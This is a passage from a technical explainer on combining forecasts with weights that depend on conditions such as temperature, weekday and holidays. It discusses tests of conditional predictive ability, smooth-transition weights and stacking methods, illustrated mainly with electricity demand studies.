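Some useful variables describe events that none of the component forecasts accounts for. Oelrich and Villani (2024), in *Modeling local predictive ability with power-transformed Gaussian process regression*, combined three models of daily bike rentals in Washington, none of which had a variable for family holidays such as Thanksgiving and Christmas. Adding a holiday variable to the weighting stage changed the models' expected ranking for Christmas Day 2012. Without it, a tree-based model was expected to do about as well as a regression, and a time-series model with changing volatility was expected to do worst. With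 it, the time-series model was expected to do well and the tree-based model to do worst by a wide margin. A forecaster who can add such a variable to the components should try that first, but a grid operator often can't change a forecast that it buys.

### Rare conditions

The Washington data cover only two years, so there were at most five earlier family holidays to learn from before that Christmas Day. The estimates of accuracy were also unreliable in general. On the median day, they predicted each model's log score better than a running average of past scores did, but their mean performance was much worse because they failed badly on some days.

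Christmas comes once a year, so a separate weight for it must be estimated from very few observations. Under the earlier assumptions, estimating the weight for two forecasts from ten Christmases adds an eighth to the expected squared error on that day, and using five adds a third. The weekday also changes from year to year. *Short-term Forecasting of Anomalous Load Using Rule-based Triple Seasonal Methods* (2014) considers forecasting a holiday from the same holiday a year before and notes the difficulty that Christmas fell on a Tuesday in 2007 and a Thursday in 2008. Christmas takes five, six or eleven years to fall on the same weekday again, and the component models have probably changed by then.

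Forecasters can group Christmas with other holidays or with Sundays, or pull its weights strongly towards the ordinary ones. Many studies leave such days out instead. Capezza and colleagues dropped special days and the last week of the year, reasoning that forecasts for those days usually need manual adjustment. Their results therefore don't show whether conditional weights help at Christmas.

During a heat wave, the weights may have to extrapolate beyond the training data. In the earlier softmax example, model B's score was $0.2 \times (T - 25)$. If the hottest day in the training data reached 32 °C, B's weight on that day was 0.80. At 40 °C the same formula gives 0.95, although the training data include no days that hot to support the higher weight. Capping the temperature at 32 °C in the weight formula, but not in the demand models, would keep B's weight at 0.80.

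### Weights need forecast weather

The weights should ideally be estimated using the weather forecasts that were available at the time, because an operator has only a forecast of tomorrow's weather. Many tests use observed weather instead. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) does so for French daily demand, to keep weather forecast errors from affecting its comparison of algorithms, and notes that an operational system would need temperature forecasts.

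Using observed weather in place of weather forecasts can harm combination weights, because it makes the components that depend most on weather look more accurate than they will be in practice. Suppose a weather-based model has a typical error of 900 MW with observed weather, and a model based on past demand has a typical error of 1,000 MW. If the errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on the weather-based model is 0.55. If weather forecast errors add an independent 600 MW, its typical error rises to 1,082 MW and its best weight falls to 0.46.

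Fay and Ringwood (2010), in *On the Influence of Weather Forecast Errors in Short-Term Load Forecasting Models*, studied this effect in Irish hourly demand up to 2000. They used only working days from January to March, which excluded Christmas and the clock change. After removing the slow trend, they trained four neural networks for each hour of the day. One used the latest 72 hours of temperature, another used wind and cloud over the same period, a third used only demand on the previous two days, and the fourth used all of these inputs. They used observed weather for training.

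They then calculated minimum-variance weights separately for each hour, without making them depend on the weather. Because they had few archived weather forecasts, they simulated the rest. Real forecast errors in Ireland tend to keep the same sign for long stretches between weather fronts, and the simulation reproduced this pattern instead of drawing an independent error each hour.

The lowest errors came from training the components on observed weather and estimating the weights with forecast weather. On the test data with simulated forecasts, this combination had a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 2.15%, compared with 2.27% for the best single network, which used only past demand. The difference was significant at the 5% level in all but one of the 24 hours. When Fay and Ringwood estimated the weights with observed weather but tested them with forecast weather, the combination did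 significantly worse.

An earlier version of the study shows a much smaller gain. Fay, Ringwood and Condon, in a 2004 conference paper of the same title, had real weather forecasts for only one month, February 2000. Their MAPE figures for the 1999–2000 test period, with the weights re-estimated for each kind of weather, were:

| Forecast | Observed weather | Simulated weather forecasts |
|---|---|---|
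| Past demand only | 2.31% | 2.31% |
| Temperature | 2.32% | 2.35% |
| Wind and cloud | 2.44% | 2.46% |
| All inputs | 2.20% | 2.21% |
| Combination | 2.17% | 2.20% |

With simulated forecasts, the combination beat the best network by only 0.01 percentage points, compared with 0.12 in 2010. Neither version reports a test in which the networks were trained on forecast weather. The evidence therefore supports estimating the weights with forecast weather, but it doesn't establish that observed weather is better for training the networks.

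Archived weather forecasts become less representative of current ones as weather services improve their models. For this reason, De Vilmarest and colleagues estimated their fixed weights on 2021 and 2022 alone. Such a short record is a bigger problem for conditional weights, which need more data than fixed ones.

### Testing a variable before fitting weights

*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) provides a test that a forecaster can run before building conditional weights. The null hypothesis is that nothing known when two forecasts are issued predicts which will have the lower loss. The working paper's procedure for one-step-ahead forecasts is as follows.

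1. Produce $n$ out-of-sample forecasts with each method, fitting the models to a limited window of recent data each time.
2. Calculate the loss difference for each pair, such as $\Delta L = e_1^2 - e_2^2$.
3. Choose $q$ variables known in advance, for example a constant and a weekend flag.
4. Regress $\Delta L$ on these variables and multiply $n$ by the uncentred $R^2$, the share of the sum of squares of $\Delta L$ that the regression explains.
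5. Compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom. With two variables, a value above 5.99 rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

If the test rejects, the forecaster can use the fitted regression to predict the next loss difference and choose the method with the lower predicted loss. Step 4 assumes that the loss differences are equally variable in all conditions. If they aren't, the forecaster can instead regress the number one on the products of $\Delta L$ and each variable, and again use $n$ times the uncentred $R^2$. Forecasts several steps ahead have overlapping errors, so the test must allow for autocorrelation. *Self-normalized tests for multistep conditional predictive ability* (2026) proposes a newer version for this case. One of its simulations uses forecasts that are equally accurate on average but not in each state, a difference that a comparison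 of average losses would miss.

The test can miss a real difference if the relevant variable is left out, and adding many irrelevant variables reduces its power. In electricity price forecasting, the variables are usually just a constant and past loss differences, according to *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020), so a significant result doesn't show whether weekends or temperature matter. Even with the right variables, the overall test doesn't identify which one is responsible, a limitation that *Conditional Method Confidence Set* (2025) tries to overcome.

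A rejection doesn't prove that conditional weights will help, either. If the regression includes a constant, the test may reject merely because one forecast is better all the time, which fixed weights can handle. It can also reject because the size of the errors changes. If one forecast is usually better and a heat wave doubles the errors of both, the difference in squared error quadruples. A heat-wave flag then predicts the difference well, even though the best weight stays the same.

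The test fits the purpose better if the forecaster replaces $\Delta L$ with the product of the fixed-weight combination's error and the difference between the two forecasts. If the fixed weight is best in every condition, this product averages zero in every condition. Under squared error with equal weights, the product is half of $\Delta L$, so the original procedure in effect tests whether equal weights are best in every condition.

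*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* (Zhu and Timmermann, 2020) proves that when two forecasts differ, the null hypothesis of equal conditional expected accuracy holds only if the expected outcome, given all available information, is their simple average. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) shows how unlikely this is, using the example of inflation forecasts from three banks. Expected inflation would have to equal the average of the first and second forecasts every month, and also the average of the first and third, which is impossible unless the second and third are identical. Since the null hypothesis is almost certainly false, the size of the predicted difference in accuracy matters more than whether the test rejects.

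Failure to reject is weak evidence too. In McCracken's simulations, the test usually detected departures from the null less than a quarter of the time unless the evaluation sample was very large. For the near-identical forecasts in the previous section, with normally distributed errors, detecting the weekend reversal with 80% probability would take about 790 independent observations, but conditional weights start to beat the estimated fixed weight at about 100. A forecaster who waited for a significant result before using conditional weights would often miss a small but real improvement.

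## How do switching and smooth-transition weights work?

After finding a useful variable, a forecaster must choose how the weights respond to it. Deutsch, Granger and Teräsvirta (1994), in *The combination of forecasts using changing weights*, proposed two simple forms. The weights can switch from one set to another when a variable crosses a threshold, or move gradually between the two sets along an S-shaped curve. In two empirical examples, these changing weights gave smaller out-of-sample squared errors than a fixed linear combination, in some cases substantially smaller.

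### Switching weights

With two component forecasts, a steering variable $s$ and a threshold $c$, the switching combination is

$$f = \begin{cases} a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 & \text{if } s \le c, \\ b_1 f_1 + b_2 f_2 & \text{if } s > c. \end{cases}$$

If the weights on each side of the threshold sum to one, the weight on forecast 1 is enough to describe that side. This weight is $w_{\text{low}}$ when $s$ is at or below the threshold and $w_{\text{high}}$ when $s$ is above it.

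Suppose model A misses the extra heating demand below freezing, so it gets a weight of 0.3 at 0 °C or colder and 0.8 when it is warmer. If A forecasts 52,000 MW for an evening and model B forecasts 54,000 MW, the combined forecast is 53,400 MW at a forecast temperature of −0.1 °C and 52,400 MW at 0.1 °C. A 0.2 °C revision to the weather forecast therefore changes the demand forecast by 1,000 MW.

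A forecaster who knows the threshold only needs to run two regressions, one on the observations below it and one on those above. But Deutsch and colleagues point out that forecasters may not know the regimes and then have to estimate them. The usual method is to try many candidate thresholds, run both regressions for each, and keep the threshold with the lowest total squared error. A search is necessary because the total changes only when the threshold passes an observation, so gradient-based optimizers don't work. Each side of the threshold also needs enough observations to estimate its own weights.

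This search makes overfitting more likely. Among a hundred possible thresholds, one will usually seem to separate two different sets of weights, even if the same weights are best everywhere. A weekend flag avoids the problem because the calendar fixes the split in advance.

Sometimes the forecaster can't observe the variable that the weights should depend on. Elliott and Timmermann (2005), in *Optimal Forecast Combination Under Regime Switching*, let the weights depend on a hidden state and found that this worked well for a variety of macroeconomic variables when they combined survey forecasts with time-series models. The forecaster then has to infer the current regime from past data and predict whether it will last. If the current regime is the high one with probability 0.8, and each regime has a 0.9 chance of continuing into the next period, the probability of the high regime in that period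 is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. This approach is reasonable for an economy whose turning points economists recognize only in retrospect. It would throw away information if the regimes were weekdays and Sundays, because the calendar gives the next state with certainty.

### Smooth-transition weights

The smooth version replaces the jump with a logistic curve:

$$w(s) = w_{\text{low}} + (w_{\text{high}} - w_{\text{low}})\,G(s), \qquad G(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma (s-c)}} .$$

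$G$ rises from zero to one as $s$ increases. The weights $w_{\text{low}}$ and $w_{\text{high}}$ are the levels at the two ends, $c$ is the point at which the weight is halfway between them, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly it moves. $G$ takes $4.4/\gamma$ units of $s$ to go from 0.1 to 0.9. With the same end weights as before and a midpoint of 0 °C, model A's weight would be:

| Forecast temperature | −5 °C | −1 °C | 0 °C | 1 °C | 5 °C |
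|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.2$ | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| $\gamma = 1$ | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| $\gamma = 5$ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

As $\gamma$ grows, the curve approaches the switch. As $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero, the weight approaches the midpoint for every value of $s$, so it becomes a fixed weight. The value of $\gamma$ depends on the units of $s$, so forecasters usually divide $s$ by its standard deviation first.

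The softmax weight for two forecasts with a linear score is a smooth-transition weight with end weights of zero and one. In the earlier example, where model B's score was $0.2 \times (T-25)$, the midpoint was 25 °C and $\gamma$ was 0.2. That weight approaches one in extreme heat, whereas a smooth-transition weight with $w_{\text{high}} = 0.8$ levels off at 0.8. The estimated plateau is trustworthy only if the sample includes days hot enough to reach it. If $G$ is 0.6 on the hottest day in the sample, the estimate of $w_{\text{high}}$ is an extrapolation. The formula does not keep the end weights between zero and one, so the forecaster has to impose that separately.

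Smooth weights make sense even when the true relationship is a sharp switch, because the operator knows only the forecast temperature. Suppose the best weight on A is 0.3 below freezing and 0.8 above, and the temperature forecast is −0.5 °C, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 °C. The actual temperature then has a 31% chance of being above freezing. If the two demand forecasts differ by about the same amount above and below freezing, the best weight on A is $0.69 \times 0.3 + 0.31 \times 0.8$, or about 0.45. Repeating this calculation for other forecast temperatures gives an S-shaped curve very close to a logistic curve with $\gamma = 1.7$. The best curve is flatter when the weather forecast is less accurate.

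A switch can capture most of the accuracy gain from a smooth curve. Suppose the true weight follows a smooth curve with $\gamma = 1$, temperatures are spread evenly between −10 and 10 °C, and the forecasts disagree equally at all temperatures. By the earlier formula for the gain from conditional weights, the best switch at 0 °C gets about 93% of the smooth curve's gain. With $\gamma = 0.2$, where the weight changes across the whole range, the switch still gets 79%. Choosing the right variable therefore matters more than the exact form of the curve, although an operator may prefer the smooth version to avoid the 1,000 MW jumps.

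Both forms assume that the weight moves in one direction as $s$ increases. A model that performs badly in both cold snaps and heat waves doesn't fit this pattern, but the forecaster can use the distance from a mild temperature, such as 16 °C, as the steering variable. If the steering variable is the hour of the day, the weights jump at midnight, because a logistic curve that runs from 00:00 to 23:30 ends the day at one set of weights and starts the next at the other.

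### Estimating the curve

For any given $\gamma$ and $c$, the smooth combination is an ordinary regression. With weights that sum to one,

$$y - f_2 = w_{\text{low}}(f_1 - f_2) + (w_{\text{high}} - w_{\text{low}})\,G(s)(f_1 - f_2) + \text{error},$$

and least squares gives both coefficients at once. The forecaster can run this regression over a grid of values for $\gamma$ and $c$ and then refine the best pair with a numerical optimizer.

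The data often provide little information about $\gamma$. In the temperature example, $\gamma = 5$ and $\gamma = 10$ give noticeably different weights only within a degree of freezing, and a winter may have few such evenings. Very different values of $\gamma$ can then fit the data about equally well. This has little effect on the forecasts, because the weights barely differ, but it is a reason not to rely much on the estimated speed of the transition.

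A more serious problem arises if the weights don't change, so that $w_{\text{low}}$ equals $w_{\text{high}}$. The parameters $\gamma$ and $c$ then have no effect on the forecast, and the data can't determine them. Standard significance tests fail in this case because the search over $\gamma$ and $c$ will find some curve that fits the noise. A forecaster can avoid this by running the modified test at the end of the previous section before fitting the curve, since that test requires neither $\gamma$ nor $c$.

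### Drawing the British demand curve

*Using combined forecasts with changing weights for electricity demand profiling* (Taylor and Majithia, 2000) applied these methods at the National Grid Company, which ran the transmission system in England and Wales. The company needed a forecast for each half-hour of the next day, both to schedule power stations and to calculate the daily price in the electricity pool, then the wholesale market.

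Forecasters first predicted the turning points of the demand curve, such as the overnight low and the morning peak. They then filled in the half-hours between them by profiling, a rule of thumb that took the pattern from a past day's demand curve. Taylor and Majithia tried a smoothing spline, a flexible curve that evens out irregularities, within this procedure and got a slight improvement.

A simplified example shows why profiling produces several forecasts to combine. Suppose the predicted turning points for tomorrow are 30,000 MW at 05:00 and 44,000 MW at 09:00. On the same day last week, demand had completed 60% of its morning rise by 07:00, which would put tomorrow's demand at 38,400 MW at that hour. Yesterday it had completed only half, which gives 37,000 MW. Either day's curve would be a reasonable choice, and each could suit a different part of tomorrow.

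In this setting the component forecasts differ mainly between the turning points and converge near them, so the weights hardly matter there. An error in the turning points affects every component forecast alike, so the weights can't correct it. Results obtained with forecast turning points, which are the ones an operator would care about, therefore contain a good deal of error that combining can't reduce.

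Taylor and Majithia wanted weights that could differ across the 48 half-hours of the day. A separate weight for each half-hour would take 47 more estimates than a fixed weight, whereas a smooth transition takes only three more.

Several criteria have been used to steer the weights, including the weather. The slope of the demand curve is another plausible candidate, because a past day may be a good template for a steep morning rise but a poor one for a flat afternoon. A daylight dummy, which is one in daylight and zero in the dark, is also plausible. Over a few weeks it works much like the time of day, but it has the same value in the late evening and early morning, so it doesn't cause a jump at midnight.

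In general, a forecaster can include a second variable $d$ by adding it inside the exponent:

$$G = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma (s-c) - \delta d}} .$$

If $d$ is a daylight dummy, it moves the midpoint of the curve from $c$ to $c - \delta/\gamma$ during the day. This works for two or three variables, but more variables require more flexible methods that fit a smooth function of each variable.

Taylor and Majithia also extended the approach to more than two forecasts. The simplest way to do so is to use one transition for all the weights:

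$$w_k(s) = (1 - G(s))\,a_k + G(s)\,b_k .$$

If the weights $a_k$ sum to one and so do the $b_k$, the mixed weights also sum to one at every value of $s$. The drawback is that all the weights change at the same speed and around the same midpoint, so one component can't gain weight at dawn while another loses it at noon unless the forecaster adds another transition.

### Testing changing weights on half-hourly data

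Taylor and Majithia found their empirical results encouraging. But the size of such a gain is generally hard to measure on a short sample, even when half-hourly data supply many observations. Suppose an operator uses a sign test to compare smooth-transition weights with fixed ones over two weeks, or 672 half-hours. The test counts the half-hours in which one method has the smaller error and compares the count with what fair coin tosses would give. If the half-hours were independent, having the smaller error in 54% of them would be significant at the 5% level. With errors as persistent as in the earlier hourly example, the two weeks would be equivalent to only about 17 independent observations, and a method would need the smaller error about three quarters of the time. The sign test also ignores the size of the errors, which RMSE measures.

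Estimating the weights on two such weeks would be just as difficult, because the three extra parameters of a smooth transition would add about 18% to the mean squared error. Two weeks also cover a narrow range of weather, so they provide little evidence of how the weights should change in a January freeze.

A single public holiday can heavily influence a two-week test. If the squared disagreement between the forecasts were ten times its usual size that day, the holiday would account for 43% of the two-week total, and so for much of how far the weights could improve or worsen the combined forecast.

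### A recent test in finance

Taylor returned to the method 25 years later to forecast financial risk. In *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, Taylor and Wang (2025) combined forecasts from up to 90 methods for six stock indices. They forecast value-at-risk, the daily return that actual returns should fall below only 2.5% of the time, and expected shortfall, the average return on the days when they do. They used smooth-transition weights that depended on volatility to blend the outputs of different combining methods, rather than the individual forecasts.

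The test covered 1,800 trading days up to May 2022. The scores below are average percentage improvements across the six indices and five accuracy measures, relative to a simple benchmark based on the last 250 days of returns. The estimation window is the number of days used to fit both the individual methods and the combinations.

| Combination | 90 methods, 1,800-day window | 6 methods, 1,800-day window | 90 methods, 900-day window | 6 methods, 900-day window |
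|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 14.1 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 15.2 |
| Weights based on each method's past score | 14.4 | 14.7 | 15.7 | 17.4 |
| Weights that minimize the combined score | 14.5 | 14.9 | 15.7 | 17.3 |
| Smooth transition | 14.3 | 14.5 | 15.4 | 17.4 |

The smooth transition beat the simple average in every column, but with the longer window its average rank was about 11 among the 20 approaches that Taylor and Wang compared. With the shorter window and six methods, it had the best average rank, 4.8, although its average score was no higher than that of weights based only on past scores.

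It is odd that a method with more to estimate moved up the ranking when it had half as much data. Taylor and Wang also shortened the window for the individual methods, and every combination became more accurate, so the change probably had more to do with how quickly the forecasts adapted to the market than with the transition curve. The closer comparison is with weights based on past scores, which used no volatility variable. They did at least as well as the smooth transition in three of the four columns and matched it in the fourth.

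## How can weights be fitted as functions of several variables at once?

A smooth transition works for one steering variable, or at most two or three. An operator may want the weights to respond to the hour, the weekday, the type of holiday and the temperature together, but there are too many combinations to fit separate weights for each. Twenty-four hours, seven weekdays and four types of day make 672 combinations even without temperature. Some, such as 3 a.m. on a bridging Monday, may occur only once or twice a year.

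Many methods avoid this by assuming that the effects add together. The weight, or the score from which it is calculated, becomes a sum with one term for the hour, one for the weekday and one for the type of day, which needs 1 + 23 + 6 + 3 = 33 coefficients instead of 672. But the weekday effect then has to be the same at every hour, unless the forecaster adds a separate term for a case such as Monday mornings.

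### Weights that are linear in the variables

The simplest version comes from Sill, Takacs and colleagues (2009), in *Feature-Weighted Linear Stacking*. They make each weight a linear function of the chosen variables $g_j$:

$$w_k(z) = \sum_j v_{kj}\, g_j(z), \qquad f(z) = \sum_k \sum_j v_{kj}\, g_j(z)\, f_k .$$

One of the variables always equals 1, so each weight has a constant part. Because the combined forecast is linear in the unknown coefficients $v_{kj}$, the forecaster can multiply every component forecast by every variable and run one regression on the products. As with any stacking method, the component forecasts must be out-of-sample.

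With two forecasts, weights that sum to one and a dummy $d$ that equals one at weekends, the regression is

$$y - f_2 = a\,(f_1 - f_2) + b\,d\,(f_1 - f_2) + \text{error}.$$

Four days of invented data, in MW, are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Day | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Demand | $f_1 - f_2$ | $y - f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 52,000 | 54,000 | 52,400 | −2,000 | −1,600 |
| Thursday | 50,000 | 49,000 | 49,600 | 1,000 | 600 |
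| Saturday | 44,000 | 45,000 | 44,900 | −1,000 | −100 |
| Sunday | 41,000 | 39,000 | 39,800 | 2,000 | 800 |

Least squares gives $a = 0.76$ and $b = -0.42$, so forecast 1 gets a weight of 0.76 on working days and 0.34 at weekends. A fixed weight would have been 0.55. Fitting Tuesday alone would give 0.8, and Thursday alone 0.6, but Tuesday counts four times as much because the forecasts were twice as far apart as on Thursday.

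With a single dummy, this is the same as running one regression for working days and another for weekends. It needs fewer coefficients than separate regressions once the forecaster adds temperature, because the term $c\,T(f_1 - f_2)$ adds only one coefficient, however many weekdays or holidays the weights already depend on.

Sill and colleagues used the method in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how many stars customers would give to films. They combined 119 models using 24 variables, such as the number of films the customer had rated, and fitted nearly 3,000 coefficients to about 1.4 million ratings. The RMSE on the test set fell by 0.23%, from 0.8634 with fixed weights to 0.8614. The first five variables produced two thirds of the gain. Several later ones slightly increased the test error, although each had reduced the cross-validated error when they added it.

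They also tried adding the 24 variables to the regression without multiplying them by the forecasts. A weekend dummy then moves the combined forecast by the same amount every weekend, whichever component is higher, so it can't shift weight from one component to another. They report that this improved the cross-validated RMSE by only one basis point (0.0001). But the RMSE they print is 0.8686, against 0.8699 for fixed weights, which is a gain of 13 basis points, about half of what the conditional weights achieved. If the printed figure is right, simply correcting for conditions also improved accuracy substantially in this case.

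The method's ridge penalty and its linear weights both need care with electricity demand. Sill and colleagues use the penalty to limit overfitting. It adds a multiple of the squared coefficients to the squared error, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. When the coefficients are whole weights, their sum shrinks too, and a sum of 0.99 takes 500 MW off a forecast of 50,000 MW. Working with $f_1 - f_2$, as above, and penalizing only $b$ and $c$ avoids this, because the weights then shrink towards a fixed weight. Linear weights can also fall below zero or rise above one. A weight of $0.5 + 0.03\,(T - 10)$ is 0.65 at 15 °C, but it reaches 1.1 at 30 °C and −0.1 at −10 °C.

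### Additive stacking

The additive stacking of Capezza and colleagues keeps the weights in range by putting the sum inside the softmax function. Each component except one, whose score stays at zero, has a score such as

$$\eta_k(z) = \alpha_k + s_k(\text{hour}) + r_k(\text{temperature}) + c_{k,\text{weekday}} .$$

The functions $s_k$ and $r_k$ are smooth curves. Each is a weighted sum of simple fixed shapes, so fitting it means finding the coefficients of those shapes. The last term is a separate number for each weekday.

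A project page at the University of Bristol describes the workflow. The forecaster splits the data into three parts, fits the component models on the first, records the density that each model gives to every outcome in the second, and uses those densities to fit the weights. The third part is for evaluation. When the weight fitting starts, the densities $p_k(y_i)$ are therefore known numbers, and the only unknowns are the coefficients in the scores, collected in $\beta$. Their values maximize the penalized log-likelihood

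$$\ell_P(\beta) = \sum_i \log \sum_k w_k(z_i)\, p_k(y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \lambda_j\, \beta^{\top} S_j\, \beta .$$

The first term is the total log score of the mixture. If model A gave a density of 1.2 to the outcome in one half-hour and model B gave 0.3, equal weights contribute $\log 0.75 = -0.29$, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 contribute $\log 1.02 = 0.02$. Fitting therefore raises A's weight in similar conditions, unless B did better in other half-hours with those conditions.

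The second term penalizes complicated curves. For a smooth curve, $\beta^{\top} S_j \beta$ usually measures how much the curve bends, so a very large $\lambda_j$ forces the curve towards a straight line and a $\lambda_j$ of zero lets it follow the noise. For effects of categories, such as individual households, the same kind of penalty can pull each effect towards zero.

Capezza and colleagues choose the $\lambda_j$ using a marginal likelihood rather than cross-validation, which would require refitting the weights for many combinations of values. The penalty is mathematically equivalent to a normal prior distribution for the coefficients, and each set of $\lambda_j$ defines one such prior. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data under that prior, averaged over all the curves it allows. A very small $\lambda_j$ gives a low marginal likelihood because it spreads the prior over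 erratic curves that mostly fit poorly. A very large one also gives a low value if it rules out the curves that fit well.

This average is an integral with no exact formula. The Laplace approximation replaces the function inside it with a bell curve around its peak, which gives

$$\log V(\lambda) \approx \ell_P(\hat\beta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log |S_\lambda|_+ - \tfrac{1}{2}\log |H| + \text{constant}.$$

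Here $\hat\beta$ holds the best coefficients for the given $\lambda$, $S_\lambda$ is the sum of the $\lambda_j S_j$, and $|S_\lambda|_+$ is the product of its non-zero eigenvalues. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply $\ell_P$ falls away from its peak. The software searches for the $\lambda$ that maximizes this expression, finding a new $\hat\beta$ for each value it tries.

The likelihood treats the half-hours as independent given the component densities. Because errors persist from one half-hour to the next, the chosen curves will tend to be too wiggly. Testing on later weeks at least shows whether this harms the forecasts.

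### Reading the fitted weights

With more than two components, the sign of a coefficient can mislead. Suppose the scores depend on a standardized temperature $x$ and equal 0 for model A, $0.5x$ for model B and $1.5x$ for model C. B's coefficient is positive, but its weight does not simply rise with temperature:

| $x$ | −2 | −0.46 | 0 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

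The reason is that the slope of each weight is

$$\frac{\partial w_k}{\partial x} = w_k\Big(\beta_k - \sum_j w_j \beta_j\Big),$$

so a weight rises only while its own coefficient exceeds the weighted average of all of them. In warm weather C holds most of the weight and pulls that average above 0.5. With A's score at zero and $\beta_C > \beta_B > 0$, B's weight peaks at $x = \log\{\beta_B/(\beta_C - \beta_B)\}/\beta_C$, or −0.46 in this case.

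Capezza and colleagues therefore measure a variable's effect on the weights themselves, using accumulated local effects. To find the effect of temperature on B's weight, the analyst divides temperature into narrow bands. For each observation in the band from 20 to 21 °C, say, the analyst calculates B's weight at 20 and at 21 °C, keeping the hour, weekday and other variables unchanged, and then averages the differences. Adding up these averages from the coldest band to the warmest gives the curve of temperature's effect on B's weight.

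Accumulated local effects change each observation's temperature only within its own band, so they stay close to combinations that occurred. Setting every observation in the year to 21 °C and averaging the resulting weights would be simpler, but that average would include January nights at 21 °C, for which the fitted weights are pure extrapolation.

### The Irish household study

Capezza and colleagues developed additive stacking to forecast the demand of individual households and applied it to Irish data. A single household's demand is much harder to forecast than a whole country's, because more of it is random and households have different habits. The researchers fitted component models to each household but estimated the weights on all the households together, which gave them far more readings than a single household supplies.

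As described earlier, the component with the largest weight differed between night and working hours, and the weight on the component with the shortest memory depended on how long the residents had been away. These patterns support the idea behind the method, but they don't measure the benefit of changing the weights.

The preprint compares the stack only with its individual components. A mixture with fixed or even equal weights can also beat its best component, so the more useful comparison is between the additive stack and such a mixture. The abstract of the 2021 journal version doesn't mention this comparison either. De Vilmarest and colleagues compared the two for French national demand and found that the error of additive stacking on forecast temperature was within 3 MW of the error with fixed weights in both test years. The Irish study also used observed temperatures, which would tend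 to favour the components that depend on temperature.

Outside demand forecasting, *Bridging Models and Modalities* (2026) does compare softmax weights with ordinary stacking. It combines the predictive distributions of two models, one trained on richer data than the other, using weights that depend on each individual's characteristics. Averaged over ten random splits of the data, predictions were better with these weights than with fixed ones in both populations it tested.

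### When there are many component models

Each additional component adds a full set of curves and category effects. If each score has the 33 coefficients from the start of this section, ten components need 297, because nine of their scores are free. The University of Bristol page on follow-up work with Capezza lists overfitting and computing time as the main limitations of softmax weights. It also describes a proposed simpler alternative for components that have a natural order, such as models based on the previous day, the previous week and the previous month.

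All the components then share one score $\eta(z)$. A set of increasing cut points $\theta_1 < \dots < \theta_{K-1}$ divides the number line into $K$ segments, and the weights are

$$w_k(z) = F(\theta_k - \eta(z)) - F(\theta_{k-1} - \eta(z)),$$

where $F$ is the logistic curve, $F(\theta_0 - \eta)$ is zero and $F(\theta_K - \eta)$ is one. With cut points at −1 and 1, a score of zero gives the day, week and month models weights of 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27. If the residents leave and the score falls to −2, the weights become 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05.

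Ten components need about 40 coefficients instead of 297, but weight can only shift towards one end of the order or the other. The method cannot give more weight to the day and month models together, and less to the week model, than the cut points already allow. Many sets of demand forecasts, such as ERCOT's mix of weather-driven forecasts and forecasts from its energy management system, have no order. The R package gamstackr, presented at the useR! 2024 conference, fits additive weights and uses known relationships between components to handle more of them.

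### Covariate-dependent stacking

Wakayama and Sugasawa (2024), in *Ensemble Prediction via Covariate-dependent Stacking*, went back to least squares and dropped the constraints, which they argue can limit accuracy and complicate the fitting. Their weights are

$$w_k(z) = \mu_k + \sum_{m=1}^{M} \gamma_{km}\, \phi_m(z).$$

The basis functions $\phi_m$ can be bell-shaped bumps, each centred on a different point in the space of the side information. The observations are grouped into clusters and one bump is centred on each, so there are more bumps where there are more data. $\mu_k$ is the fixed part of the weight, and the coefficients $\gamma_{km}$ raise or lower the weight near each centre.

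A bump can cover a combination of conditions, such as hot Sunday afternoons, without a special term. But covering many variables at once takes a great many bumps, a problem that additive scores avoid. Bumps have an advantage in extreme weather, because their influence fades and the weights return to their fixed parts. If the hottest bump is centred on 30 °C and has a width of 5 °C, then at 40 °C its influence is 14% of its peak, and at 45 °C it is 1%. With softmax scores that are linear in temperature, the weights would keep moving towards zero or one.

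The coefficients minimize the squared error of the combined out-of-sample forecasts plus a ridge penalty, $\sum_k \lambda_k \sum_m \gamma_{km}^2$. The penalty does not apply to $\mu_k$, so a strong penalty turns the method into ordinary stacking with fixed weights.

Wakayama and Sugasawa set the strength of the penalty with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating unobserved quantities and updating the parameters that govern them. They treat the $\gamma_{km}$ of component $k$ as random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau_k^2$, and the errors of the combination as normal with variance $\sigma^2$. The penalty that matches these assumptions is $\lambda_k = \sigma^2/\tau_k^2$. From some starting values, the algorithm repeats two steps until the estimates settle:

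1. Given the current $\mu_k$, $\tau_k^2$ and $\sigma^2$, calculate the mean and covariance of all the $\gamma_{km}$.
2. Subtract the varying part of the combination from the outcomes and regress the rest on the component forecasts to update $\mu_k$. Then update $\sigma^2$ from the residuals, and $\tau_k^2$ from the average squared size of the $\gamma_{km}$, with an allowance for their uncertainty.

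If a component's best weight hardly varies, its $\gamma_{km}$ come out small, which lowers $\tau_k^2$ and raises the penalty on them. The method thus sets how much each component's weight should vary. Each step is a short matrix calculation.

Their theoretical result is an oracle inequality, which compares the fitted combination with the best one that any choice of coefficients could produce. For large enough samples, the fitted combination's expected loss is at most a constant times the sum of the best combination's loss, including its penalty, and a remainder. Wakayama and Sugasawa conclude that the extra loss from using a flexible weight function becomes negligible as the held-out data grow. But the result doesn't specify the constant, so an operator can't use it to determine whether two years of data are enough.

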